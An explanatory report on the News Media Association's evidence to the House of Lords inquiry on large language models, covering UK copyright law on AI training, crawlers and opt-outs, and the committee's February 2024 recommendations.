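# The News Media Association's Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry on Large Language Models

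## The inquiry, the News Media Association and UK copyright law in 2023

The News Media Association (NMA) is the trade body for national, regional and local news publishers in the United Kingdom. In 2023 it sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Much of that text comes from the web, and a good deal of it is journalism still in copyright. Developers had used much of this journalism without permission, and publishers held that developers should have asked and paid for it. The committee agreed with the publishers on the principle in its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, and told the government that it had a duty to act.

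### The News Media Association

The Newspaper Society and the Newspaper Publishers Association merged in November 2014 to form the News Media Association (NMA). The NMA says it exists to promote publishers' interests to government and regulators, and that its members direct its work through committees. InPublishing reported at the launch that the first board's officers came from Archant, News UK and Newsquest, a mix of national and regional groups. Members publish about 900 titles, from *The Times*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* to the *Monmouthshire Beacon*. The NMA values the sector at £4 billion and puts its readership at about 46 million adults a month. Owen Meredith has been chief executive since July 2021.

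The NMA's members have money at stake in the copyright question because they depend on subscriptions, advertising beside articles, and licences to reuse their work. The NMA described how LLMs affect this income in *Sustaining Trusted Journalism in the Age of AI*, a briefing from March 2024, some months after its evidence to the Lords. A reader who gets the substance of a story from a chatbot has less reason to subscribe and never sees the page that carries the advertising. Licensing depends more directly on the law. Publishers can sell licences to their archives if developers need permission to train on articles, but they have much less to bargain with if the law lets developers copy freely.

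The NMA was therefore an interested party, and its forecasts call for some caution. The 2024 briefing predicts falling revenue and less original reporting. The *NMA Response to Ofcom's Consultation on its proposed Plan of Work 2025/26*, from January 2025, describes the loss as already under way, with AI summaries and chatbots displacing search traffic and advertising revenue, and smaller regional publications most exposed. Neither document gives figures for these losses.

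### The inquiry and its witnesses

The committee covers the media and the creative industries as well as digital policy, but this inquiry began with a focus on technology and regulation. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, opened it on 7 July 2023. In the public notice, the House of Lords' *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), the committee said it would examine what had to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the risks and opportunities of LLMs.

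The full call for evidence had six questions:

- What course will LLMs take over the next three years?
- Which opportunities and which risks will matter most in that time?
- Does the government's AI White Paper of March 2023, with its other policies, deal adequately with LLMs?
- Do the UK's regulators have enough expertise and resources?
- Which regulatory and non-regulatory options could address the risks and make use of the technology?
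- How does the UK's approach compare with those of other jurisdictions, notably the EU, the US and China?

None of the six mentions copyright. The committee raised the subject in the preamble, where it called intellectual property rights over the use of training data "uncertain". It also named four regulators on which it would focus: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body that handles copyright policy, was not among them. A publisher who wanted to write about copyright had to do so under a broader heading, such as risk or the adequacy of government policy. Many rightsholders did, including collecting societies, authors' groups, a picture agency and record companies, and copyright got its own chapter in the 2024 report.

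The deadline for written evidence was 11:59pm on 5 September 2023, according to the inquiry's UK Parliament web page, *Large language models*. The committee reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence and heard 41 expert witnesses. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser.

The NMA gave only written evidence (reference LLM0029). The witness list in the 2024 report marks those who gave oral evidence with an asterisk, and the NMA's entry has none. The committee held its hearing on copyright on 7 November 2023. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models inquiry takes evidence on copyright, data privacy, system safety* (2023) names the four people invited: Dan Conway of the Publishers Association, Arnav Joshi of the law firm Clifford Chance, Richard Mollet of the information company RELX, and Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property academic at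 Brunel University London. The Publishers Association is a separate trade body from the NMA. The *Financial Times*, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and the National Union of Journalists also sent their own written submissions.

Meredith did appear before the same committee two years later, on 4 November 2025, but for a different inquiry, on AI and copyright. The transcript is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). His testimony there is not part of the evidence for the 2024 report.

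### How news text enters a model

Copyright law concerns copying, so the dispute depends on where in the process a copy is made. A news article can pass through five main steps.

1. **Crawling.** A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically. It requests an article from the publisher's server and saves what comes back. *A copy arises here*, on the computers of the developer or of whoever ran the crawl. Search engines use crawlers too, to build their indexes.
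2. **Building the dataset.** Engineers strip out menus and advertisements, filter the text and merge it with text from elsewhere. *Each saved version is a further copy*, and it may last for years.
3. **Conversion to tokens.** Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The article becomes a string of numbers. The same software can turn that string back into words, so *the tokenised file is arguably a copy as well*.
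4. **Training.** The model receives the tokens in batches and predicts each next token from the ones before it. After each batch the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes more probable. *Loading the batches makes short-lived copies in memory.* The weights are what remains at the end.
5. **Retrieval.** The weights hold nothing about events after training. To answer a question about today's news, a chatbot or search engine looks up fresh articles and places their text in the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. The NMA's briefing uses the industry's word for this, "grounding". *Fetching the article makes a copy, and the answer may contain another* if it repeats the article's wording.

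The status of the weights is harder to settle. The committee, drawing on the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, wrote that a finished model contains only statistical representations of its training data and may not "hold" the works. The News Media Association points to memorisation, in which a model trained repeatedly on the same text can become able to reproduce long stretches of it word for word. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can retain only faint statistical traces of most articles and still be able to reproduce a few in full.

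The NMA counted five news publishers' sites, including *The Guardian*'s, among the ten largest sources in C4, a dataset that Google has used for training. However, this ranking does not measure how much each source adds to a model's abilities, so it does not establish a fair price.

Retrieval probably matters more to newspapers than to novelists, because so much of the value of news depends on its being recent. Unlike training, retrieval continues after a product goes on sale, for as long as people ask it questions. In a later report, UK Parliament's *The future of news*, the committee described how AI summaries that draw on several sources were disrupting the traditional idea of internet search. Publishers could lose readers to summaries of that day's stories even if they won every argument about training.

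### The Act and its exceptions

The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* governs copyright in the UK. Under section 16, a person infringes copyright by doing any of a list of restricted acts, or authorising someone else to do them, without the owner's licence. The act may involve the whole work or, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on an earlier newspaper case explains, a "substantial part" of it. The first restricted act is copying, and lawyers often call the owner's right to control it the reproduction right.

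Section 17 of the Act defines copying broadly, as reproducing a work "in any material form", which "includes storing the work in any medium by electronic means". Subsection (6) extends it to copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. On that wording, saving an article to a disk is copying, and holding it in memory for a moment during training appears to be copying too, whether or not anyone reads the copy.

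Copyright protects only the expression in a work, not the facts, so a rival newspaper or a chatbot may report the same event in its own words. The Act also applies only to what people do in the United Kingdom. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers often train their models in the countries with the most flexible copyright laws. A developer who crawls and trains abroad may never perform a restricted act in the UK.

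A developer working in the UK without a licence has to rely on copyright exceptions, which permit certain uses without the owner's consent. Two exceptions were relevant in 2023.

Text and data mining (TDM) is the copying and analysis of large bodies of material by computer to find patterns, and AI training is one form of it. Section 29A allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for "computational analysis", provided the analysis is "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The copy must acknowledge the source unless that is impossible in practice. Contract terms that try to forbid such copying are unenforceable, so a publisher cannot remove the exception through its terms of use.

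The exception dates from 2014. *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers, warns that it does not cover any purpose that directly or indirectly makes a profit. The law firm Bristows, in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), called the exception very narrow and thought it left the UK at a competitive disadvantage in data mining. A company building a commercial chatbot plainly falls outside the exception. The company cannot take over a university's dataset instead, because subsection (2) makes it an infringement to transfer a copy made under the exception to anyone else, or to use it for another purpose, without the copyright owner's authority.

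**Section 28A: temporary copies.** This exception came into the Act on 31 October 2003 and implements an EU directive. Under section 28A, making a temporary copy does not infringe copyright if the copy meets all of these conditions:

- it is "transient or incidental";
- it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- its sole purpose is to enable either a transmission in a network between third parties by an intermediary, or "a lawful use of the work";
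- it has "no independent economic significance".

A developer can plausibly argue that the copies in memory at step four are transient and essential to the process. The exception is much harder to apply to the dataset at step two, because engineers keep and reuse it. The lawful use condition may also be circular, since whether training is a lawful use is itself in dispute. A publisher will say that copies used to build a product worth billions have economic significance, and the developer can reply that the value lies in the model, not in the temporary copy. The committee recorded disagreement over whether the exception applied.

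In mid-2023, the definition of copying in UK law favoured publishers, and the only exception written for data mining did not cover commercial uses. But publishers could rarely tell what developers had copied, or in which country, and no UK court had yet ruled on whether training an LLM infringes copyright.

### From the 2022 proposal to the working group

A year before the inquiry opened, the government planned to settle the question of data mining in the developers' favour. In October 2021 it had opened a consultation on AI and intellectual property, which asked, among other things, whether to deal with data mining through licences or exceptions (UK government, 2021). It announced its decision on 28 June 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. Anyone with lawful access to a work would be able to mine it without further permission, for commercial purposes as well as for research. Ministers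 presented the change as a benefit of leaving the EU and said it would make UK copyright law "among the most AI and research friendly in the world". The law firm Fieldfisher noted that rightsholders would not be able to opt out.

The government argued that copyright owners would keep control over access to their work. They could still charge for access, and would lose only the ability to charge extra for mining. This control would have been more useful to a newspaper with a paywall, which could at least have sold the developer a subscription. A newspaper that published openly on the web and relied on advertising would have had nothing to charge for, since any visitor, including a crawler, arguably had lawful access already.

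The Lords committee objected to the IPO's plans in January 2023, in its report *At risk: our creative future*. It said the plans took too little account of the potential harm to the creative industries. The legal news site Mondaq quotes its call for the IPO to "pause its proposed changes" immediately and assess their effect on those industries. Complete Music Update (2023) expected the music business to welcome the committee's recommendations. When the NMA wrote to the committee later that year, the committee had already sided with rightsholders on the most important policy proposal in the field.

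Within weeks, on 1 February 2023, the intellectual property minister, George Freeman, announced that the government would drop the broad exception, as the music publishers' body MPA (2023) reported the next day. He confirmed this in a written answer on 2 May, which Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2023) reproduces, and said that the government would instead work with developers and rightsholders on a code of practice "by the Summer".

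The government had announced the plan for a code in March, in its response to a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser. Computer Weekly reported that the IPO would write guidance to help AI firms access copyrighted work as an input to their models, with protections for rightsholders such as labels on AI output. A firm that committed to the code could expect rightsholders to offer it a reasonable licence. The government said it aimed to make licences for data mining "more available", a considerable change from the year before, when it had aimed to make them unnecessary.

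The IPO's working group, with members from the technology, creative and research sectors, first met on 5 June 2023. At the end of June, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the IPO published the group's terms of reference and a list of its members. The code was to be voluntary, and the two sides had not settled whether developers needed licences. Rightsholders who believed the law already required permission had little reason to accept less in a code, while developers who disagreed had little reason to pay. The group asked the IPO for more time, as a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament shows, but did not reach an agreement. When written evidence to the Lords closed on 5 September 2023, the talks were still going on and the code was still official policy.

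## What news publishers and AI developers told the committee

The NMA's submission, LLM0029, was not accessible at the time of writing. The closest guide is the NMA's March 2024 briefing, though the NMA may have put its case differently in 2023. The 2023 submissions from the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, address many of the same issues.

The NMA argued that news is costly to produce and valuable for training, and that developers use it without a licence to build products that compete with publishers for readers. Publishers then earn less and report less, and eventually the models get worse because there is less reliable text to train them on. By early 2024 there was good evidence that developers valued news and used it unlicensed, and that products able to compete with newspapers existed. The claims about lost readers and revenue, reduced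 reporting and worse models were predictions.

### News as training data

Developers agreed that good text makes better models. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 21 November 2023 that the amount of data was not currently a limit and that its quality was more interesting. Edited journalism is presumably high-quality data. The NMA does not estimate in its briefing how much worse a model would be without it, or how much reporting costs.

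The best evidence of unlicensed use came from OpenAI. It had been due to appear alongside Ghahramani, but nobody was available, so it sent written answers dated 5 December. OpenAI (2024) listed three sources of training data: publicly available information on the internet, information licensed from third parties, and information from its users and human trainers. It added that copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including forum posts and scraps of code. If so, much of the publicly available information was in copyright, and OpenAI had bought no licence for it.

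OpenAI defended its use of copyrighted work by saying it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", and that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old would not meet people's needs. This is probably true, but publishers wanted developers to pay for copyrighted work, not to do without it. The Financial Times said there were "legal routes to access our content" that developers had chosen not to take. Microsoft, Meta and the image-generator company Stability AI warned that restricting data would produce weaker or more biased models. This is also a reason to give developers access to the data, but not a reason to make that access free.

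OpenAI had already made a deal with the Associated Press, an American news agency. OpenAI described its talks with rightsholders as a way to reach material that was "otherwise inaccessible", and to display content beyond what copyright law allows. It believed the law already permitted training on open web pages, and did not describe the talks as payment for such training. The deal is therefore evidence that news has a price, but not that OpenAI accepted a duty to pay for training. The licensing market grew later, and in *NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright* (2026), the News Media Association's chief executive, Owen Meredith, said that AI companies had begun to license trusted journalism.

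### From lost readers to worse models

By March 2024 Microsoft had built the technology behind ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, and Google was testing Search Generative Experience, which put an AI answer above the usual links. The NMA said both products would keep readers away from publishers' sites, though it had not measured the effect. During the committee's later inquiry into the future of news, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity described a shift from keyword searches to longer questions. In its report on that inquiry, the committee said it expected technology platforms to keep coming between publishers and their readers.

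DMG Media told the committee that AI tools "could make it impossible to produce independent, commercially funded journalism". In its submission, which Tobitt (2024) quotes at greater length in *Copyright, news and gen AI*, DMG asked what incentive a media company would have to publish reliable news once machines could gather other people's reporting and sell it as a publisher would. Guardian Media Group said the threat to open publishing on the web arguably mattered more to it than to any other news publisher, because its mission is to make its journalism as widely available as possible.

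The economic reasoning is sound about the direction of the effect, since a publisher that loses income will, other things being equal, employ fewer reporters. The size of the effect was unknown, however, and licence fees could replace some of the lost income. OpenAI argued that its tools raise productivity and lower production costs for creative businesses. They might help newsrooms too, although software that drafts copy does not do reporting work such as attending council meetings. The NMA also suggested that a sharp drop in original reporting could do more harm than disinformation made with AI, but it offered no way of comparing the two.

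The final step in the NMA's argument was "model collapse". Researchers use this term when models trained over several generations on the output of earlier models accumulate errors and lose rarer patterns. The NMA predicted that journalism would decline until AI companies had "nothing to train on but [their] own outputs", and that models would then fail because of their own misinformation. Ghahramani gave some support to a milder form of this worry, telling the committee that AI-generated text on the web could degrade the quality of data. But he also said that developers could train models on synthetic data, though it was technically challenging.

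The NMA's scenario also requires older text to disappear, but developers can keep their archives of articles from before the decline. Those archives would not cover recent events, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news depends on somebody having reported it. This part of the NMA's case would have been stronger if it had been based on the supply of new reporting.

### The dispute over temporary copies

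The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 7 November 2023 was mainly about copyright, and the panel included no specialist AI developer. The closest to one was Richard Mollet of RELX, which builds AI tools as well as publishing research and legal information, but he agreed with the publishers.

Dan Conway of the Publishers Association said that LLMs infringed copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" when developers collected, stored and handled text. He cited Books3, a database of 120,000 pirated titles that he said models had ingested, and model output that he thought could only have come from published books. His evidence concerned books, not newspapers, though the technical process is much the same. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright academic who said she represented neither side, thought that developers needed a licence to ingest works and to run the program on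 them, and potentially for the output.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe then asked why this counted as copying rather than reading. Conway replied that software has to copy a text to process it, and that this alone is enough for copyright to apply. He expected developers to rely on the exception for temporary copies, but said it would not fully apply. The exception requires the original work to have no economic value, he said, and publishing is a £7 billion industry.

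Conway misdescribed the test, which concerns the economic significance of the *temporary copy*, not the original work. A temporary copy of a valuable book in a computer's memory may have no economic significance of its own. Conway's earlier point about storage was stronger.

Bosher distrusted the comparison with reading, because a person reads a novel to enjoy it, while a company feeds text to a model to build a business. She thought the purpose of the activity mattered more than the technique. Her argument is a persuasive account of why creators deserve payment, but it is incomplete as a legal test because the Act's definition of copying does not mention motive. Purpose becomes relevant when a developer claims an exception, especially the one for non-commercial data mining. Bosher argued in her written evidence that the exception for transient copies was narrow and did not cover LLMs.

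Microsoft argued the opposite in its written evidence, saying that mining "publicly available and legally accessed works should not require a licence" because copyright does not extend to ideas and everyone should have the right to read and learn from a work. Microsoft was right about ideas, but it still needed an exception for the copy that a computer makes to extract them. It seemed less confident in its evidence to the committee's later inquiry on AI and copyright, where it complained that UK law "does not provide clear assurance" that such analysis is legal.

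Other developers said less about UK law. OpenAI believed that "copyright law does not forbid training" but cited no provision. Stability AI relied on fair use, a defence in American law. Mollet suspected that the companies had another country's law in mind, and Bosher doubted that fair use was as clear as they claimed, given how many developers were in court over it. Ben Brooks of Stability AI had told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that models do not store their training data. Ghahramani accepted that rightsholders' concerns would be "very valid" if a model reproduced their work directly, and said Google took measures to prevent this. Both answers concern the finished model, but the publishers' main legal complaint was about copies developers made before the model existed.

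The NMA's first request in 2024 was for ministers and the IPO to clarify that developers must ask for consent before they scrape a site. In 2023, the Financial Times had asked for a similar statement that developers "require licences" to train on protected work. It feared that much of the damage to publishers would be done before the courts ruled, and it thought a clear policy would lead developers to negotiate in good faith. A government statement would not bind a judge, but it could strengthen publishers' position in negotiations.

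The NMA also wanted any developer trading in the UK to obey UK copyright law, wherever it had trained its model. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, agreed that compliance should be a condition of entering the market. The 1988 Act covers only acts done in the UK, so this would have been a new rule rather than a clarification. Lord Foster of Bath showed why rightsholders wanted it when he asked Bosher which law governs a model built in the United States and then adapted in Britain. She said that a copyright owner can generally sue where the harm occurs, though it would depend on the case. The chair asked her to send a fuller answer in writing.

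### Why secret training data weakens a right

A publisher that sues for infringement has to show that a particular company copied particular articles, and that it did so in the UK. The copies are on the company's computers, and the publisher can see only what the model produces. A model can learn from an article without repeating a sentence of it. PRS for Music said this made infringement "very complicated, if not impossible" to identify, and redress costly to pursue. Bosher reminded the committee that copyright is a private right, so it is largely up to the owner to enforce it.

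Secrecy also hurts publishers in negotiations, because they do not know what the buyer has already taken. Publishers could point to C4 and Books3, but not to datasets that companies had assembled and kept private, because outsiders had been able to inspect only the former.

Rightsholders proposed several remedies:

- **A right to ask.** Conway said that an author should at least be able to ask a developer whether it had used a book, and get a reply. He conceded that this would not work at scale.
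- **A searchable repository.** He preferred a central index of the works that models had ingested, which owners could search for themselves.
- **A regulator in the middle.** The NMA suggested in 2024 that developers give a regulator the details of their training data. A publisher could ask the regulator whether its content was there and, if so, get a detailed account of what the developer had used.
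- **A published summary.** Mollet pointed to the European Parliament's proposal that developers publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the protected works they had used.

The NMA's scheme would spare developers from showing their whole datasets to competitors, but it would need a regulator with the staff and expertise to answer thousands of requests.

Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said it was "technically not possible" to trace a word or sentence in a model's output to one source, or even to a handful. He was probably right about text that a model generates from its weights, and this counts against the part of the NMA's request that covered outputs. But the request also covered inputs, and a publisher needs only a list of the dataset's contents to check whether its articles were included. The source is also known when a chatbot has just looked up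 an article, and Ghahramani told the committee that Google's AI search results already carried links. Andrulis said that Aleph Alpha did not hide the data that others would need to reproduce its work.

Mollet dismissed the argument that there was too much data to list, since developers were already handling all of it. PRS for Music said that record-keeping should have been part of the design from the start. A harder problem is that a list of web addresses does not show who owns the material at each address. A newspaper could use the list to find its own site, but not copies of its articles on other sites.

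### DMG Media's crawler problem

Publishers have one practical way to refuse crawlers, a website file called robots.txt that specifies which pages each named crawler may visit. A newspaper can tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away by adding two lines to the file. DMG Media said it had this step "under active consideration".

Google was a harder case. DMG said that Google ran several crawlers and did not make clear how far each fed search, AI or both. A newspaper that let them all in would keep its place in search results, but its articles might go into an AI product that answered readers' questions without sending them to the newspaper. If it blocked them, it might protect its articles but disappear from search. DMG said that visitors from search were worth less than direct visitors but still brought in significant revenue, especially for smaller publishers. Very few publishers had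 blocked Google.

A publisher in this position has a right to refuse but cannot realistically use it. DMG also thought this could affect competition between developers. Newspapers could block OpenAI without losing search traffic but could not do the same to Google, so Google might use its dominance in search to gain an advantage in generative AI.

Guardian Media Group said it had found ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sending crawlers to UK news sites for what it called search optimisation. The Guardian understood that the crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance had not published the code a site needed to block them.

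In 2024, the NMA proposed requiring developers to identify their crawlers and use a separate one for each purpose, so that a publisher could allow the search crawler and block the AI one. It also asked for heavy penalties when crawlers ignored a publisher's signal. Blocking does not always keep an article out of AI answers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reported research by the think tank IPPR in which Perplexity often cited BBC content although the BBC blocked its crawlers. In the committee's later inquiry, a witness said that Google still combined its search and AI crawlers, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The NMA welcomed a later proposal by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for a conduct requirement on Google's treatment of publishers in search.

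### Opt-in and opt-out

Stability AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha all favoured an opt-out, under which developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. Stability AI said it already ran one, and that a duty to obtain licences first would "stifle AI development" and push the work to more permissive countries. Its warning carried some weight because the company was based in the UK. But it also had good reason to oppose a licensing rule, because Getty Images was suing it in the High Court over the use of Getty's pictures for training.

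The best support for the developers' position came from Mollet, who was on the rightsholders' side. EU law already let commercial companies mine text unless the owner had expressly reserved its rights, and he said that this system "operates tolerably well", although it was early days. The system depends on permissions that a crawler can read. Mollet explained that a publisher can attach these to everything on its own platform, but that it is harder to attach them to a single work circulating elsewhere on the internet. Both cases apply to news, because articles first appear on the publisher's site and other sites then copy them.

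Getty Images objected to the opt-out on principle, calling it an "ask for forgiveness later" approach, contrary to a law that requires permission in advance. Bosher likewise said that an opt-out makes sense only inside an exception, and that without one the starting position is that the owner's permission is required. Publishers' Licensing Services, which manages collective licences for publishers, raised the practical objection that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned.

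How much this matters depends on how often developers train new models. Arnav Joshi, the lawyer on the November panel, said in a discussion of personal data that they normally did so every six months or every year. On that timetable, a late objection could still affect later models, but only if the developer also removed the articles from its stored dataset. Blocking a crawler stops future visits but does not delete the copies already collected.

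Guardian Media Group wanted an opt-in because of its experience with ByteDance. The choice between an opt-in and an opt-out is largely about who should do the work. Under an opt-out, every publisher has to discover each new crawler and find out how to block it, and a small local paper may have nobody to do this. Under an opt-in, the developer has to find the owners and ask them, which is a very large task for a model that learns from trillions of words.

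### Whether licensing could work

Rightsholders disagreed about how ready the licensing market was. The Copyright Licensing Agency said collective licences, which cover many owners' works in one agreement, already gave developers a "practical" way to obtain data. Conway wanted a mix of direct deals for large owners and voluntary collective licences for smaller ones, but said the collective option was "not on the market yet". Mollet said scientific publishers had licensed text and data mining to researchers and companies for years. Those publishers hold large, orderly collections, which makes them easier to deal with than the web as a whole. The IP Federation thought a licensing framework was "not feasible for large scale AI".

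A local newspaper might have a licence to sell but lack the bargaining power to get a fair price for it. In 2024, the NMA proposed that the CMA use powers in a bill then before Parliament to make the largest technology companies trade with publishers on "fair and reasonable terms". It wanted ministers to steer the CMA to prioritise search engines with built-in LLMs.

Baroness Harding asked the November panel how the two sides might reach a working market. Mollet doubted that they were very far apart and hoped they would agree on the IPO code. Conway also supported the talks, but said they would "run aground" unless technology companies first acknowledged that copyright applied to what they were doing. He asked the government for a prompt statement of principle, and for legislation if the talks failed.

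## What the February 2024 report said about copyright and the government

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made its strongest criticism of the government in the last of its report's eight chapters, which covers copyright. In the executive summary, the committee supported the government's overall approach to AI and congratulated it on making the UK one of the leading countries in the field. But it said ministers had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and so neglected commercial opportunities and more immediate risks. On copyright, it had "even deeper concerns about the Government's commitment to fair play".

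The two complaints were related. The AI White Paper, the government's main statement of policy, had left copyright out of its scope. The committee also noted some critics' view that talk of catastrophic risk distracted policymakers from problems such as copyright infringement.

The committee was also more open to new law on copyright than on LLMs in general. It advised against extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs, because the technology was too new and a bad law might stifle innovation. It treated copyright differently, presumably because Parliament had legislated on it long ago and the question was whether the existing Act still worked. Tobitt reported that Baroness Stowell said when the report came out that copyright was an issue the government "can get a grip of quickly".

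### Why the committee thought the government was too slow

Viscount Camrose, the Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023, at its last public hearing. Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked him for the government's legal position on using copyrighted material to train LLMs. He replied that it was difficult to give one answer because the question came up in so many contexts.

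Lord Foster of Bath asked whether a developer should pay for the data it uses. Camrose answered that copying protected material generally infringes copyright unless the owner has given permission or an exception applies. He added that copyright protects creative content but not the information within it, so the answer might vary from one model to another. Baroness Stowell asked whether the government would formally state how it interpreted the law. "I worry about committing to that," Camrose said, because a statement that suited one use might not suit another.

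The committee wrote that it was disappointed the government "could not articulate its current legal understanding". This is slightly harsh, because Camrose had stated the general rule, which favours publishers unless an exception applies. But he would not say whether any exception covered commercial training, which was what publishers and developers disagreed about.

The committee also quoted Camrose's remark that the government was "waiting for the courts' interpretation". It did not quote his later reply to Baroness Featherstone, who said that owners of intellectual property could not wait for the cases to finish. He agreed with her and said he "did not want to give the impression" that the government was waiting for the outcome. He said the government was instead pushing hard for a voluntary agreement.

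The omission makes the government look more passive than Camrose claimed it was. But it does little to weaken the committee's argument, because a voluntary agreement would not have clarified the law, and the agreement was late. Camrose had hoped for a code by the end of 2023, but said that both sides had asked him to wait until they had finished debating it. Baroness Stowell told him that agreement seemed further away than he might hope.

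Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked why voluntary agreements should govern LLMs when other kinds of copying had needed clear law. Camrose called this "an absolutely fair point". He answered that AI can copy far more material far more quickly, and that a developer who means to infringe copyright can easily train a model in another country. Strict rules in the UK might therefore achieve little on their own.

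The remaining option was to let the courts settle the issue. Rob Sherman of Meta, who had appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November, thought this would take "a decade or more". The committee added that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, or the parties might settle without a ruling. Citing the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, it said that in the meantime rightsholders would lose out and disputed business practices would become normal. The committee concluded that the government "cannot sit on its hands for the next decade".

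The ten-year figure was one witness's estimate, and his company arguably stood to gain from delay. It was still useful to the committee because developers could hardly dismiss it as a publisher's exaggeration. Tobitt reported that in December 2023 a High Court judge had sent Getty Images' claim against Stability AI to a full trial, so a first ruling was likely to come much sooner than ten years. But that case was about pictures, and the losing side could appeal, so it might not settle the position of newspapers for years.

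### Unfair, but not necessarily unlawful

The committee's main finding about developers was a moral one. It wrote "We do not believe it is fair" for technology companies to use rightsholders' data commercially without permission or payment and to make vast sums from it. It was much more careful about the law, reporting the opposing legal arguments without choosing between them. It said that extracting text from websites "may" involve a temporary copy, and called the application of the law to LLMs "complex". It did not say that training infringes copyright, a question that a parliamentary committee has no power to decide.

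The committee came close to an accusation when it wrote that the value of LLMs to society "does not warrant the violation of copyright law or its underpinning principles". The reference to principles matters because a company can go against them without breaking the Act. The committee listed three: to reward creators for their efforts, to prevent others from using works without permission, and to encourage innovation. It said that the current legal framework was "failing to ensure these outcomes occur".

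This could mean that the law already forbids unlicensed training but is failing because owners cannot find out what developers copied and so cannot enforce their rights. It could also mean that the law permits such training and Parliament would have to change it. The committee did not say which it meant, and asked the government to work it out.

Publishers had good reason to prefer the first interpretation. The News Media Association writes on an undated web page, *AI & Copyright*, that the current regime "generally strikes the right balance" and that significant new exceptions could be highly damaging to news publishers. If the Act is sound, publishers need only clarity and enforcement. A bill to amend it would be risky for them, because Parliament could use the same bill to create the broad exception that ministers had dropped in 2023.

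### The five recommendations

The committee made five recommendations on copyright. The table lists them alongside the News Media Association's requests from its March 2024 briefing.

| Paragraph | What the committee recommended | What the NMA wanted in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 247 | The government should publish its view on whether copyright law protects rightsholders sufficiently, given recent advances in LLMs. If this identifies major uncertainty, it should set out options for updating legislation so that copyright principles remain future-proof and technologically neutral. | A clear statement that developers must ask for consent before they scrape a site |
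| 249 | If the IPO talks have not settled the matter by spring 2024, the government must put forward options and get ready to end the dispute for good, with new legislation if that is needed. | Urgent action by policymakers |
| 252 | The IPO code must ensure that creators can fully exercise their rights, whether under an opt-in or an opt-out. Developers should make clear whether their crawlers collect data for generative AI training or for other purposes. | Consent first; a separate, identifiable crawler for each purpose; heavy penalties for ignoring a publisher's signal |
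| 256 | The government should work with licensing agencies and the owners of data repositories to create larger, high-quality data sources at the scale that LLM training needs. It should also use public procurement to encourage good practice. | Use of the CMA's powers to make the largest technology companies trade with publishers on fair terms |
| 259 | The IPO code should include a mechanism for rightsholders to check training data. | A regulator that holds details of training data and answers publishers' questions about it |

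The committee and the NMA agreed on the subjects that needed attention, but the committee usually asked for less. In paragraph 247, for example, it asked the government to publish its view but did not ask it to take the position the NMA wanted. The government could have met that request by saying that a copyright exception covered some kinds of training, which would have weakened publishers' position in negotiations.

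The deadline was the firmest of the five, because the committee wrote "must" where it mostly wrote "should", and spring was only weeks away. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association had asked for something similar, a "legislative handbrake" in case the talks broke down. But missing the deadline would only oblige the government to set out options and prepare. The committee gave no date for a bill and did not say what it should contain.

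The committee did not take a side on opt-in versus opt-out. It called these "difficult decisions" and required only that creators be able to exercise their rights under whichever system the code adopted. This may have been tactful while the working group was still talking, but it left open the question on which publishers and developers disagreed most. Later that year the committee warned against an opt-out in its report on the future of news, according to the News Media Association's *Future of News Report Highlights Huge Importance Of Copyright to Creative Sectors* (2024).

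The committee's recommendation on crawlers would have solved only part of the problem DMG Media described. Even if Google had declared that one crawler served both search and AI, publishers could not have blocked only the AI use without the separate crawlers the NMA proposed. The committee also distinguished AI training from "other purposes", which could include fetching today's news for a chatbot's answer as well as ordinary search.

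The committee's recommendation on data drew on evidence from BT and Jisc, an education technology body, which both saw a role for the UK in building large curated datasets. The committee thought licensed collections might also address developers' warning that strict rules would drive AI work abroad. It noted that some content aggregators reportedly already offered access to trillions of words. Licensed collections would only partly address that concern, since in Britain they would have to compete with text that developers could take for free elsewhere.

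The committee was also vague about money. In the executive summary it said the government should "invest in" such datasets, but in paragraph 256 it asked the government only to work with those who own or license the data. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body, wanted the government to restrict public purchases of products "built upon infringement of UK creators' rights". The committee softened this to using procurement to encourage good practice. It did not address the price of licences or the weak bargaining position of local newspapers.

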